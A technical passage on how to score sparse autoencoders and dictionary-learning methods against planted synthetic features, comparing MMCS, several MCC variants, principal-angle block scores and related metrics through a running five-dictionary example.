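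Many SAEs also fix every learned direction at length 1, as Conjecture did. If the planted directions have length 1 too, the ratio is then always 1, and any shrinkage appears in the activations. Suppose training has to reproduce a coefficient of 1 with an activation z, and minimises the squared error plus a small penalty on z:

(1 − z)² + 0.2·z

The minimum is at z = 0.9, so the activation is 10% too small even if the direction is perfect. MMCS and the length ratio wouldn't show this, and neither would correlation if every activation shrank by the same factor. To detect it, the experimenter has to compare the sizes of the activations directly with the planted coefficients.

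### Why wide dictionaries score well

MMCS depends on which dictionary comes first. When the planted dictionary comes first, adding learned features can never lower the score. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) explain the consequences for a score of the same form, which they use to compare neurons in two networks. They call it semi-matching because every neuron in the first network gets a partner, while neurons in the second may have several or none. It compares tuning curves rather than directions; a tuning curve describes how strongly a neuron responds to a range of stimuli.

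Khosla and Williams give an example with three networks. X and Y have three neurons each, and no neuron in X resembles any neuron in Y. Z has six neurons, which together cover the tuning curves of both. The semi-matching score from X to Y is 0, but the scores from X to Z and from Y to Z are both 1. Someone who read these scores as similarities would conclude that X and Y are both identical to Z but have nothing in common with each other. The score from Z to X is only 0.5, because half of Z's neurons have no match in X. Soft matching, their proposed alternative, gives 0.5 in both directions.

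MMCS has the same weakness in the running example. A dictionary containing d1, d2, d3, d4 and both of E's mixtures has an MMCS of 1, whichever of the two bases for that plane the experimenter planted. A wide dictionary can also score highly without containing all the planted directions. Engels and colleagues found that an SAE with ten learned features spread them around the circle. If they were evenly spaced, neighbours would be 36 degrees apart, and d3 and d4 would each be within 18 degrees of the nearest one, a cosine of at least 0.95. Together with exact copies of d1 and d2, these ten features would have an MMCS of at least 0.976. B scores only 0.854, although it describes the same plane exactly with two features. Extra features raise the score by narrowing the gaps between directions. Random directions do this too, so MMCS needs a chance level for comparison.

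Experimenters can limit this effect by fixing the size of the dictionary. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues matched each planted feature with its nearest learned one, but gave every SAE as many learned features as they had planted. In their simpler setting, the TopK SAE recovered nearly all of the planted features and the other three SAEs recovered almost none, so width can't explain the difference. Fixing the size doesn't stop two planted features from sharing a match, because an SAE could merge them into one learned feature and still reach the fixed size by adding an unrelated one. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which plants between 3,072 and 12,288 features, prevents sharing by matching each planted feature with a different learned feature before comparing directions.

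## What changes when features are matched one to one?

Dictionary D merges the planted features d1 and d2 into a single learned feature, (d1+d2)/√2. Under MMCS, d1 and d2 can both match this feature, so each contributes a cosine of 0.707. If each learned feature can match only one planted feature, either d1 or d2 is left unmatched. Researchers who impose this rule usually report a mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average similarity of the matched pairs. MCC reveals merging better than MMCS but handles rotation no better, and papers use the name for at least three different calculations.

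### Choosing the pairs

One-to-one matching starts from a table with a row for each planted feature, a column for each learned feature and the similarity of each pair in the corresponding cell. It then solves the assignment problem, which is to choose the cells with the largest possible sum without using any row or column twice.

Greedy matching, which repeatedly takes the largest remaining cell and crosses out its row and column, fails on a small table given by Chevallier and colleagues. A dash in the table stands for any cosine below their detection threshold of 0.99.

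| | Learned 1 | Learned 2 | Learned 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted 1 | 0.998 | 0.996 | – |
| Planted 2 | 0.997 | – | – |
| Planted 3 | – | – | 0.995 |

The greedy method first takes the 0.998 match between planted atom 1 and learned atom 1. That uses up the only good match for planted atom 2, so the detection rate is 66%. Pairing planted atom 1 with learned atom 2 instead leaves learned atom 1 free for planted atom 2, which raises the rate to 100%.

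Ten features can be matched one to one in 3.6 million ways, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying them all. It starts from a table of the dissimilarity between each pair of features, defined here as 1 minus their similarity, and looks for the complete matching with the lowest total. Subtracting a constant from a whole row or column lowers the total of every complete matching by the same amount, so the best matching stays the best. The algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns in this way, never letting an entry go negative, until it can build a complete matching from entries that are zero. That matching is the best because no other can have a total below zero.

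Suppose the cosine between planted atom 2 and learned atom 2 is 0.98. In thousandths, planted atom 1 has costs of 2 and 4 for the first two learned atoms, and planted atom 2 has costs of 3 and 20. Subtracting the smallest cost in each row leaves 0 and 2 in the first row and 0 and 17 in the second. Subtracting 2 from the second column then leaves 0 and 0 in the first row and 0 and 15 in the second. Planted atom 1 can be matched to learned atom 2, and planted atom 2 to learned atom 1, because both entries are 0. Larger tables usually need more rounds.

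Greedy matching lowers the mean cosine much less than it lowers the detection rate. The three high cosines among the first two planted and learned atoms imply that planted atom 2 lies within about 13 degrees of learned atom 2, so their cosine, shown as a dash, is at least 0.973. The mean cosine is therefore at least 0.988 under greedy matching, compared with 0.996 under the best matching.

The Hungarian algorithm can also undercount detections, because it maximises the sum of the similarities and not the number above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.99, and one row contains 0.999 and 0.991 and the other 0.991 and 0.985. The algorithm picks 0.999 and 0.985, which detects one atom, although the other matching detects both. Replacing each similarity with 1 if it passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, before running the algorithm, avoids this.

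### Three calculations called MCC

The name comes from nonlinear ICA, a method for recovering independent coefficients after a nonlinear function has mixed them. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, planted 20 signals, mixed them with a neural network and reported the mean correlation between the true signals and their estimates. Their theory guaranteed recovery of only a certain function of each signal, here essentially its absolute value, so they applied that function to the true signals before computing the correlations.

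*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) spells out the matching step, which is to correlate every planted signal with every learned one and then solve the assignment problem. Bing, Ninad and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions*, write the result as a formula for m planted and m learned features:

activation MCC = max over π of (1/m) · Σᵢ |corr(aᵢ, z_π(i))|

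Here aᵢ is a planted coefficient, z_π(i) is the activation of its partner, and π runs over all one-to-one matchings.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the same name for a score that involves no correlations. They fill the table with absolute cosines between planted directions and decoder directions, run the Hungarian algorithm and compute

direction MCC = (1/min(L, m)) · Σ |cos(fᵢ, gⱼ)|

where the sum runs over the matched pairs and L is the number of learned features.

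Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, drop the one-to-one rule. They work with sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For each concept, they pick the feature whose activation has the largest absolute correlation with it on the training sentences. They then average the correlations of the chosen features on 1,007 separate test sentences. Using separate sentences is sensible because a feature picked by luck in training has no advantage in the test. But they may pick the same feature for two concepts, so the score resembles MMCS more than it resembles the other two MCCs. In dictionary D, d1 and d2 would share the merged feature again.

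Their formula also selects features by absolute correlation but keeps the sign when it averages. In dictionary B, the coefficient of d3 has a correlation of 0.707 with one learned block feature and −0.707 with the other. Sampling noise determines which of them is matched to d3, so the score for B is either 0.854 or 0.5. The problem is worse for concepts with two values, such as voice. Mueller and colleagues give each value its own yes-or-no variable, and because "active" and "passive" are exact opposites, both variables are matched to the same feature. Applied literally, the formula would then average a correlation with its own negative and give voice a score of zero. An experimenter who borrows the formula should use either absolute or signed values for both selection and averaging.

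### The five changes again

The table compares MMCS with the two one-to-one scores, each divided by the number of planted features. For the activations, suppose d1 and d2 each fire on 10% of data points, always with coefficient 1.

| Dictionary | Verdict from the generator | MMCS | Direction MCC | Activation MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reordered, rescaled) | correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (block rotated) | correct | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
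| C (d1 split) | depends on the purpose | 1 | 1 | 0.922 |
| D (d1 and d2 merged) | wrong | 0.854 | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| E (d1 and d2 rotated) | wrong | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

Both MCCs handle reordering and scaling correctly, but they also give a perfect score to a dictionary with a flipped d1 or a block stretched along only one axis. MMCS with absolute cosines does too.

The one-to-one rule helps when a dictionary merges planted features. D's score falls from 0.854 to 0.677, below that of every other dictionary. Padding the dictionary no longer hides the merge. If D had a second copy of d3 as a fourth learned feature, the planted feature left over from the merge would have to be matched to that copy, with a cosine of 0, and the score would still be 0.677.

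B and E tie again. Turning two features within their plane never gives them the same best match among the learned features, so matching one to one doesn't change either score. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) also uses a version of activation MCC that first fits a linear map between the two sets of activations, but that would raise both B and E to 1.

For activation MCC, the tie depends on d1 and d2 having equal variance. If d2 fired on only 1% of points, E would score 0.816 and B would still score 0.854. B would then correctly rank above E, but only because the firing rates differ. At these unequal rates, a version of E that rotated d1 and d2 by only 20 degrees would score about 0.92, above B.

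### What to divide by

D has three learned features for four planted ones. Its matched cosines add up to 2.707, so it scores 0.902 if the sum is divided by three and 0.677 if it is divided by four. Dividing by three makes D look better than the correct dictionary B. C has five learned features for four planted ones. Its matched cosines add up to 4, so it scores 1 if the sum is divided by four and 0.8 if it is divided by five.

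When the score is divided by the smaller of the two feature counts, missing features don't lower it. Joshi and colleagues built encoders that reproduced some of ten planted factors perfectly, apart from scale, and left out the rest. Activation MCC stayed at 1.0 even when only one factor remained.

This matters for SynthSAEBench, whose standard generator has 16,384 planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 learned features, because they expect SAEs for real language models to learn fewer features than the models have, though that number is unknown. An SAE that recovered 4,096 of the planted features exactly would have a direction MCC of 1 under their formula, but 0.25 if the denominator were the number of planted features. Their denominator makes sense for measuring how clean the learned features are, since an SAE of that width could never recover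 more than a quarter of the planted ones. But a reader who takes the score as the share of planted features recovered could overestimate that share by a factor of four.

The benchmark's uniqueness score doesn't detect this problem. In D, the three learned features have three different best matches, so uniqueness is 1 even though the dictionary doesn't distinguish d1 from d2.

Dividing by the number of planted features penalises a method for leaving out features that carry no extra information. In the electrical circuit, a method that returns only temperature and current loses no information, but it would score 0.5. Joshi and colleagues found that no existing metric detects this kind of redundancy when a factor depends on several others.

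Under either denominator, leaving out a feature scores better than merging it with another. A dictionary of d1, d3 and d4 scores 1 or 0.75, while D scores 0.902 or 0.677. This ranking is reasonable if the experimenter wants each feature to detect one thing, but less so if they want every planted feature to be at least partly represented. Reporting the matched sum with the numbers of planted and learned features can avoid most of the confusion, because readers can then compute any of these versions of the score.

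### When directions and activations disagree

Dictionary C scores 1 on directions and 0.922 on activations because its two copies of d1 point the right way but take turns firing. The correlation between d1 and one copy follows from the firing probabilities. Let d1 fire with probability p and coefficient 1, and let each copy fire on a random half of those occasions. Write a for the planted coefficient and z for the activation of one copy. The product a·z is 1 exactly when this copy fires, which has probability p/2, so

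cov(a, z) = p/2 − p·(p/2) = p(1 − p)/2

var(a) = p(1 − p)

var(z) = (p/2)(1 − p/2) = p(2 − p)/4

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

r = √((1 − p)/(2 − p))

At p = 0.1, this correlation is 0.69. It approaches 0.71 as d1 becomes rarer and falls to 0.58 if d1 fires half the time. The other three planted features still have perfect matches, so activation MCC is (0.69 + 3)/4 = 0.922. In a dictionary with thousands of features, one such split would hardly change the mean, so the individual correlations are worth reading too.

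The two copies need not share the work equally. If one copy fires on a fraction s of the occasions, the same steps give

r = √(s(1 − p)/(1 − s·p))

which is close to √s for a rare feature. At p = 0.1, a copy that handles 90% of the occasions has a correlation of 0.94, and one of ten equal copies has a correlation of 0.30. Direction MCC is 1 in all these cases.

The drop in activation MCC comes from the copies taking turns, not from the number of copies. When Joshi and colleagues duplicated factors so that every copy carried the full coefficient, activation MCC did not change. When they spread each factor over several codes, such as its sine and cosine, activation MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten. Bing and colleagues make the same distinction in the definition of correct recovery they use, which allows redundant learned variables as long as each one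 is zero or a fixed multiple of a single planted variable. Full copies meet that condition, but the copies in C do not, because each is inactive on half the occasions when d1 fires.

A feature's activations can also match a planted feature better than its direction does. Suppose d1 fires on 10% of points and d2 on 1%, both with coefficient 1. The merged feature in D still lies 45 degrees from d1, with a cosine of 0.71, but its activation has a correlation of 0.95 with the coefficient of d1 because d2 rarely fires. The feature therefore detects d1 well, but using its direction to add d1 to a network's activations would add just as much of d2.

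### Distorted activations

Pearson correlation reaches 1 only if the activation is a linear function of the planted coefficient. Many methods don't guarantee a linear relationship. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that, even in a favourable case, their model determines each signal only up to a strictly monotonic function, which may stretch or squeeze the scale but keeps the values in order. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* treats a high MCC as evidence of recovery up to a separate function of each signal, but Pearson correlation falls as that function becomes less linear. If the planted coefficients are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the method returns their cubes, the correlation is 0.95.

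Spearman's rank correlation avoids this by replacing each value with its position in the sorted list before computing the correlation. The cubes are in the same order as the originals, so their rank correlation is 1. Joshi and colleagues compared the two versions of activation MCC and found that the rank version stayed flat as they strengthened the distortion.

However, rank correlation works poorly for sparse features. If a feature fires on 10% of points, the other 90% tie at zero and get the same average rank. Then 99.6% of the variation in the ranks comes from whether the feature fires, rather than how strongly. Suppose the coefficients are spread evenly between 0 and 2 when the feature fires, and an SAE fires on exactly the right points but with random strengths from the same range. The Pearson correlation drops to 0.73 because the information about strength is lost, but the rank correlation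 stays above 0.99.

Tiny errors can have the opposite effect. Suppose the SAE gets every strength right but adds a negligible positive activation on a random half of the points where the feature is silent. Pearson correlation stays near 1, but rank correlation drops to 0.55 because these values break the tie at zero and spread those points over almost half of the ranking. Setting very small activations to zero first would prevent this, but the experimenter would have to choose and report a cutoff.

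Rank correlation doesn't raise B's score either, because a rotation mixes two coefficients and no function of one coefficient alone can undo that. Each block coefficient has a rank correlation of 0.69 with its partner, slightly lower than the Pearson value.

### Nearly tied pairs

When several matchings have almost the same total, small changes in the similarities can change the pairs while barely affecting the score. If no similarity in the table changes by more than 0.01, the best average can't change by more than 0.01 either, but the algorithm may switch to a completely different set of partners. In C, for example, sampling noise determines which copy becomes the partner of d1, so a researcher studying "the feature for d1" could pick a different one after each new sample.

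A simple check is to forbid one pair, solve the assignment problem again and measure how far the average falls. In dictionary A, forbidding the correct partner of d1 lowers the average from 1 to 0.5, because a second planted feature also has to be matched to a different partner. In the table from Chevallier and colleagues, forbidding the match between planted atom 1 and learned atom 2 lowers the average by less than 0.01.

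In B, forbidding a pair inside the block does not lower the total matching score, because all four cosines between d3, d4 and their two possible partners have the absolute value 0.707. The partner that a results table lists for d3 is therefore arbitrary. In the full row for d3, the squares of the two cosines are 0.5 each and add up to 1, so d3 lies entirely in the plane of the two learned features. One-to-one matching keeps only one of these cosines, which is not enough to show that d3 lies in that plane.

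## How should rotation inside a planted subspace be scored?

A score can credit dictionary B for finding the plane of d3 and d4 only if it compares planes instead of single directions. Principal angles describe how two subspaces of any dimension, such as planes, are oriented relative to each other, and they do not depend on the axes chosen inside either one.

### Principal angles

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to all the earlier pairs, until there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. Two planes in three-dimensional space always share a line, so their first principal angle is 0 and their second is the angle at which they cross.

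Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, give the standard calculation, which needs no search. Start with an orthonormal basis for each subspace, meaning perpendicular vectors of length 1. If two learned features are not perpendicular, subtract from the second its component along the first, then rescale both to length 1. Put the planted basis vectors in the columns of a matrix U and the learned ones in the columns of V. The product UᵀV is then a table of cosines between the two bases. Its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main perpendicular directions, are the cosines of the principal angles:

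cos θᵢ = σᵢ(UᵀV)

For the block in B, the rows of UᵀV are (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). One-to-one matching uses one entry from each row, which gives two scores of 0.71. But UᵀV as a whole is a 45-degree rotation, which preserves lengths, so both singular values are 1 and both principal angles are 0.

Rotating the planted basis inside its subspace replaces U by UQ, where Q is a rotation or reflection, so the product UᵀV becomes Qᵀ(UᵀV). The stretching factors stay the same because Qᵀ only rotates or reflects the result. Rotating the learned basis multiplies the product by a rotation on the right, which also leaves the stretching factors unchanged.

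Principal angles also accept blocks that are not rotations. The first step makes any two independent directions in the plane perpendicular, so a block of d3 and 2·d4 also gets angles of 0, although the running example's generator rules out stretching one axis. Two learned features in the plane that are only 1 degree apart get angles of 0 too. That pair is both wrong and fragile, because an error that tips one feature by about 1 degree towards d1 turns the plane they span by 45 degrees. An experimenter can catch both cases by computing the singular values of the learned block features before making them perpendicular. The ratio of the largest to the smallest is 1 for the blocks in A and B, 2 for the stretched block and about 115 for the nearly parallel pair.

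### From angles to one distance

Ye and Lim list several ways to combine k principal angles into a single distance. Three common ones are

geodesic distance = √(θ₁² + … + θₖ²)

chordal distance = √(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₖ)

projection distance = sin θₖ, where θₖ is the largest angle

If a distance between subspaces of equal dimension does not change when the whole space rotates, it depends only on the principal angles between them, so such distances differ only in how they weigh those angles. Suppose one method finds a plane at angles of 0 and 45 degrees to the planted one, and another finds a plane at 30 and 30 degrees. The chordal distance is 0.71 for both. The projection distance is 0.71 for the first and 0.50 for the second, because it depends only on the largest angle. The geodesic distances are 0.79 and 0.74.

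The chordal distance is the easiest to compute, because its square is k minus the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV. For B's block, the four squared entries are 0.5 each and add up to 2, so the distance is 0. Names for these distances vary between papers, so a report should print the formula. *Metrics for Multivariate Dictionaries* (Chevallier, Barthélemy and Atif, 2013) uses "projection" for a distance that Ye and Lim call Procrustes.

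Two subspaces of different dimensions have only as many principal angles as the smaller one has dimensions. Ye and Lim prove that using just these angles gives the distance from the smaller subspace to the nearest subspace of its own dimension inside the larger one. This distance is 0 whenever one subspace contains the other. The line along d1 and the plane of d3 and d4 are therefore both at distance 0 from the whole four-dimensional space, even though they are perpendicular to each other. Khosla and Williams found the same fault in semi-matching.

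Ye and Lim address this by counting every missing angle as 90 degrees, which adds 1 to the squared chordal distance for each extra dimension in the larger subspace. The plane of d3 and d4 is then at distance √2 from the whole space.

### The whole span says almost nothing

Comparing the span of the entire learned dictionary with the span of all the planted features can give an incorrect dictionary a perfect score. In the running example, A, B, C and E each span all four dimensions, so all four get a perfect score, even though E is incorrect. D also does if missing dimensions aren't penalized, because its three-dimensional span lies inside the planted one.

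Comparing spans is even less informative under superposition. In the 100-dimensional space that Korznikov and colleagues used, almost any 100 random directions span the whole space, so a dictionary that had learned nothing would be at distance 0 from the planted one.

The same thing happens with coefficients if the experimenter predicts each planted coefficient from all the learned activations together. Lachapelle and colleagues scored several existing methods this way on synthetic data with ten planted factors. Most got a high R², the share of variance that the prediction explains, but a low MCC. The activations these methods learned contained the information about the factors but mixed the factors together, which is the same fault that E has.

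### Comparing block by block

Principal angles are informative when the experimenter compares each planted block separately. The blocks have to come from the generator. In the running example, they are {d1}, {d2} and {d3, d4}, where a single feature counts as a one-dimensional block.

Planted features should not be grouped just because a method confuses them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a synthetic model in which some learned features change from one training run to the next, while the subspace they span stays much more similar than chance. The generator had planted individual features in that subspace, so scoring it as a block would have hidden the method's failure to learn them individually. The paper recovers them by subtracting the well-learned features from selected data points and clustering what remains, which in the ideal case consists of exactly the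 planted features.

Next, the experimenter assigns learned features to blocks. One way is to give each block as many slots as it has dimensions and fill the slots by solving the assignment problem from one-to-one matching. The similarity between a learned feature and a slot is the length of the feature's projection onto the slot's block, after scaling the feature to length 1. Both of B's rotated features have projections of length 1 onto the plane of d3 and d4, so they fill its two slots. In E, each mixture has a projection of length 0.71 onto d1 and onto d2, so both ways of assigning the mixtures to those slots give the same total similarity.

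The last step compares the span of the features in each block's slots with the block itself:

block score = (1/m) · Σ over blocks of (cos θ₁ + … + cos θₖ)

Here m is the total number of planted features and k is the dimension of the block. A missing angle counts as 90 degrees and adds nothing to the score. If every block is one-dimensional, the block score equals the version of direction MCC that averages over all planted features.

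| Dictionary | Verdict from the generator | Direction MCC | Whole-span score | Block score | Learned features left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reordered, rescaled) | correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B (block rotated) | correct | 0.854 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C (d1 split) | depends on the purpose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D (d1 and d2 merged) | wrong | 0.677 | 1 | 0.677 | 0 |
| E (d1 and d2 rotated) | wrong | 0.854 | 1 | 0.854 | 0 |

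B now scores above E. It still does if E turns d1 and d2 by only 20 degrees, in which case B scores 1 and E scores 0.97. MMCS and direction MCC both rank that version of E above B.

The formula gives a two-dimensional block twice the weight of a single feature. Averaging over the three blocks instead would lower E to 0.805 without changing B. Either weighting is defensible, but their scores could differ a lot in a generator with a few large blocks and many single features.

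When a method returns groups of features, the experimenter can match whole groups to blocks. For example, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) replaces each direction in an SAE's decoder with a small subspace that the SAE switches on or off as a whole. The table for the Hungarian algorithm then has a row for each planted block and a column for each learned group. A suitable entry is the sum of the cosines divided by the larger of the two dimensions. With this score, a group containing d1, d3 and d4 would have a similarity of 2/3 with the planted plane, and a group containing only d3 would have 1/2.

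### Overlapping blocks and surplus features

Assigning learned features to blocks is easy in the running example because the blocks are perpendicular, but in superposition they overlap. Suppose a fifth planted feature, d5, points 30 degrees out of the plane of d3 and d4. A learned feature that copies d5 exactly has a projection of 0.87 onto that plane. A rule that gave the d3 and d4 block every learned feature with a projection above 0.8 would wrongly include the copy. Assigning each learned feature to the block onto which it has the longest projection would place the copy correctly with d5.

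That rule fails too if the learned feature is somewhat inaccurate. If it leans 20 degrees from d5 towards the plane, it is only 10 degrees from the plane, so its direction fits the wrong block better. Its activations can help identify the right match, since a learned version of d5 should fire when d5 fires and not when the plane's block does. Unrelated features are also more likely to match larger blocks, because a random direction tends to have a longer projection onto a subspace with more dimensions.

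Dalili and Mahdavi avoid the problem in their theory by assuming that the cosine between directions in different blocks never exceeds a small number μ, and that fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) blocks fire at once. With μ = 0.1, up to five blocks may fire together. With d5 in the generator, μ would be at least 0.87, and only one block could fire at a time.

Duplicate features cause a different error. If a dictionary contains d1, d2, d4 and two copies of d3, both copies fit the block's slots perfectly, and the assignment may leave d4 out. The block score would then be 0.75, because the two copies span only a line, even though the dictionary contains the whole plane. The experimenter can prevent this by filling the slots one at a time and counting only the part of each new feature that is perpendicular to the features already chosen.

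The score should penalize extra features in a group. Adding a feature can only enlarge the group's span, and a larger span can never have larger principal angles with the planted block. Without a penalty, the best strategy would be to put the entire dictionary in every group, which brings back the whole-span comparison.

Counting missing angles as 90 degrees penalizes a difference in dimension, but the penalty can be too harsh. For example, ten learned features might be spread evenly around the planted circle, each tilted 5 degrees out of the plane in its own direction. They span ten dimensions, so their chordal distance from the plane is at least √8 = 2.83, twice the largest possible distance between two planes. Yet the matrix of these features has two singular values of about 2.2 and eight of about 0.09. The plane spanned by the singular vectors for the two large values is within about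 2 degrees of the planted plane. Keeping only the k strongest directions of a group before computing angles gives a fairer comparison.

It also hides surplus features, since ten get nearly the same score as two. The experimenter must therefore also limit the number of features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) defines success as a small, fixed group of learned features reconstructing every point of a planted curve or surface to within a set error. Its score is an R² that allows only as many features as the planted subspace has dimensions.

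Bhalla and colleagues planted such shapes in 128 dimensions and trained SAEs with 512 features. The restricted R² peaked when about four features fired per data point. When fewer fired, unrelated shapes shared features, and when more fired, many redundant features covered each shape. A score based only on the group's span would not have detected this redundancy.

For an SAE, limiting the number of features to the subspace's dimension is slightly too strict. SAE activations are non-negative, so covering a plane around the origin takes at least three directions unless a constant offset helps. The experimenter should state the limit and report the number of surplus features next to the score.

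### Block scores in signal processing

In *Metrics for Multivariate Dictionaries*, an atom is a table of numbers with one column per channel, such as an electrode in a brain-wave recording. The columns of each atom span a subspace, so a dictionary is a collection of subspaces. Chevallier and colleagues compare dictionaries using two distances. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any subspace in either dictionary to the nearest one in the other. For the Wasserstein distance, each dictionary's subspaces get equal shares of a fixed weight, and the weight is moved from one dictionary to the other with the least total movement, counted as weight times distance. If both dictionaries have the same number of subspaces, this is the same as finding the best one-to-one matching.

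They planted 135 atoms, each with ten channels of 20 samples, and built 2,000 training signals, each from three atoms. In one version, they also rotated the channels of each atom at random before adding it to a signal, which changes the atom's columns but leaves their span unchanged. They then ran 80 iterations of a learning algorithm designed for such rotations. The Wasserstein distance based on chordal distances showed steady improvement, but the same distance based on the atoms' individual entries showed none.

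A detection rate with a threshold of 0.99 stayed at 0 in this test, while one with a threshold of 0.97 reached about 75%. The strict threshold caused the zero, not the rotations, because Chevallier and colleagues had aligned each learned atom with its planted counterpart before computing the rate. The evidence that a score needs to ignore rotation comes from comparing the two Wasserstein distances. The percentages based on these distances need careful interpretation, because two unrelated subspaces of this size score about 29% on the same scale.

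Independent subspace analysis looks for independent groups of coefficients and has its own usual score. *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution* gives an example with two Beatles songs in stereo. Each song is a two-dimensional block, and the method tries to separate the songs without having to identify their left and right channels.

The score starts from a matrix G that turns planted coefficients into learned activations. The experimenter divides G into blocks and adds up the absolute values in each, which gives a smaller table with entries gᵢⱼ. *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution via Linear Prediction* (2007) defines the Amari index for M blocks as

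r = 1/(2M(M − 1)) · [Σᵢ (Σⱼ gᵢⱼ / maxⱼ gᵢⱼ − 1) + Σⱼ (Σᵢ gᵢⱼ / maxᵢ gᵢⱼ − 1)]

The index is 0 if each learned block depends on exactly one planted block, and 1 if all the entries are equal. That paper's blocks all have the same size, but *Towards Nonstationary, Nonparametric Independent Process Analysis with Unknown Source Component Dimensions* (2010) applies the formula to blocks of different sizes. In the running example, A and B score 0. E scores 4/12 = 0.33, because two rows and two columns each contribute 1.

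Like principal angles, the index allows any invertible mixing inside a block, but its value depends slightly on the planted axes when recovery is imperfect. If the activation for d1 includes a tenth of d3's coefficient, the corresponding entry is 0.10. If the experimenter had described the same block with axes turned by 45 degrees, the entry would be 0.14. Taking the root of the summed squares instead of adding absolute values would remove this dependence. The formula also doesn't apply directly to C or D, because it requires as many learned features as planted ones.

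### The right plane with the wrong coefficients

Principal angles between directions do not involve the encoder. If B's encoder returned random numbers for the block, its decoder would still span the right plane and its block score would still be 1.

A circle tiled by many one-sided features is a subtler case. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* shows SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features trained on a circle, where each feature fires on one arc. Adding features lowered the training loss slightly, and the sparsity penalty helps explain why. To represent a point halfway between d3 and d4, the planted basis needs activations of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41, while a single feature pointing straight at the point needs only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, if the penalty on total activation is not too large, adding such a direction can lower the expected loss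 even when the dictionary already contains a complete basis for the block.

In an idealised version with eight evenly spaced features, only the feature nearest a point fires, and its activation is the point's projection onto it. The eight features span the planted plane exactly, so both principal angles are 0. But reconstructing a point from a single feature leaves an error of up to 0.38 on a circle of radius 1. Bringing the largest error below 0.01 would take 315 features.

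The experimenter can check the coefficients by fitting a linear regression that predicts each planted coefficient in the block from the activations of the features assigned to that block. The regression explains 95% of the variance with all eight tiles but only about 31% with the best two, whereas B's two signed features explain all of it. So the number of features the regression may use matters as much here as it does for spans.

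Canonical correlation is a symmetric version of this check. It applies the principal-angle calculation to lists of planted coefficients and learned activations, with one entry per data point. After subtracting each list's mean, we build one orthonormal basis for the planted lists and another for the learned lists, then multiply the transpose of one by the other. The singular values of this product are the canonical correlations. Both are 1 for B, about 0.97 for the eight tiles, and close to 0 for the random encoder.

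An SAE can score well on average and still fail completely on part of the block. Suppose it has learned d3 and d4 exactly but replaces negative activations with zero. Where both coefficients are negative, neither feature fires, so every angle in that quarter of the circle gives the same activations. A linear regression still explains 86% of the variance, and the best possible nonlinear one explains 95%. Plotting the prediction error against the angle θ would show the failure.

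Experimenters need nonlinear regression when the generator determines a block only up to a nonlinear change. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) defines a block as recovered when some set of learned coordinates, as many as the block has, is a smooth and invertible function of the planted block alone. They tested this by trying to recover the joint angles of a simulated robot arm from videos, without labels. They used a flexible nonlinear regression to predict the angles from the coordinates set aside for the block, and compared its R² with the R² from all the learned coordinates.

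With 32 learned coordinates and ordinary training for reconstruction, the block's coordinates gave 0.23 and all coordinates together gave 0.77. When Acartürk and colleagues added a term that pushes information about the joints into the block, the figures became 0.61 and 0.67. Comparing the block with all coordinates separates information that the method lost from information that it put in the wrong place. The extra term moved most of the information into the block but lost some of it overall.

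However, this R² tests only half of their definition, because it measures whether the learned block contains the planted one but not whether it contains anything else. A learned group with activations for d1, d3 and d4 would still predict the coefficients of d3 and d4 perfectly. To detect the extra feature, the experimenter can also try to predict the coefficients outside the block from the group. If those coefficients are independent of the block, this should fail for a group with nothing extra in it. Alternatively, a single regression can cover all blocks at once while allowing each planted coefficient to depend only on its own block's features, as Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022) do in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*.

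## How should split and merged features be scored?

MMCS and direction MCC both give dictionary C a perfect score because they ignore the extra copy of d1. Activation MCC falls to 0.922, but a merge elsewhere in the dictionary or a little noise in every activation could lower it just as much. The cause matters when improving the SAE, because a smaller dictionary might fix a split but would probably make a merge worse.

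### Copies, pieces and absorption

Several learned features can represent one planted feature. In the mildest case, they are exact copies that fire on the same occasions, so any one of them detects the planted feature. In C, only one copy fires on each occasion. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, point out that two learned features can share a direction and still have an activation similarity of 0, as the copies in C do.

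An SAE can also split a general feature into specific ones. Suppose the generator plants "animal", "dog" and "cat", and every animal is either a dog or a cat. An SAE might learn only the sums animal + dog and animal + cat. One of these fires whenever an animal appears, but no single learned feature represents animals in general.

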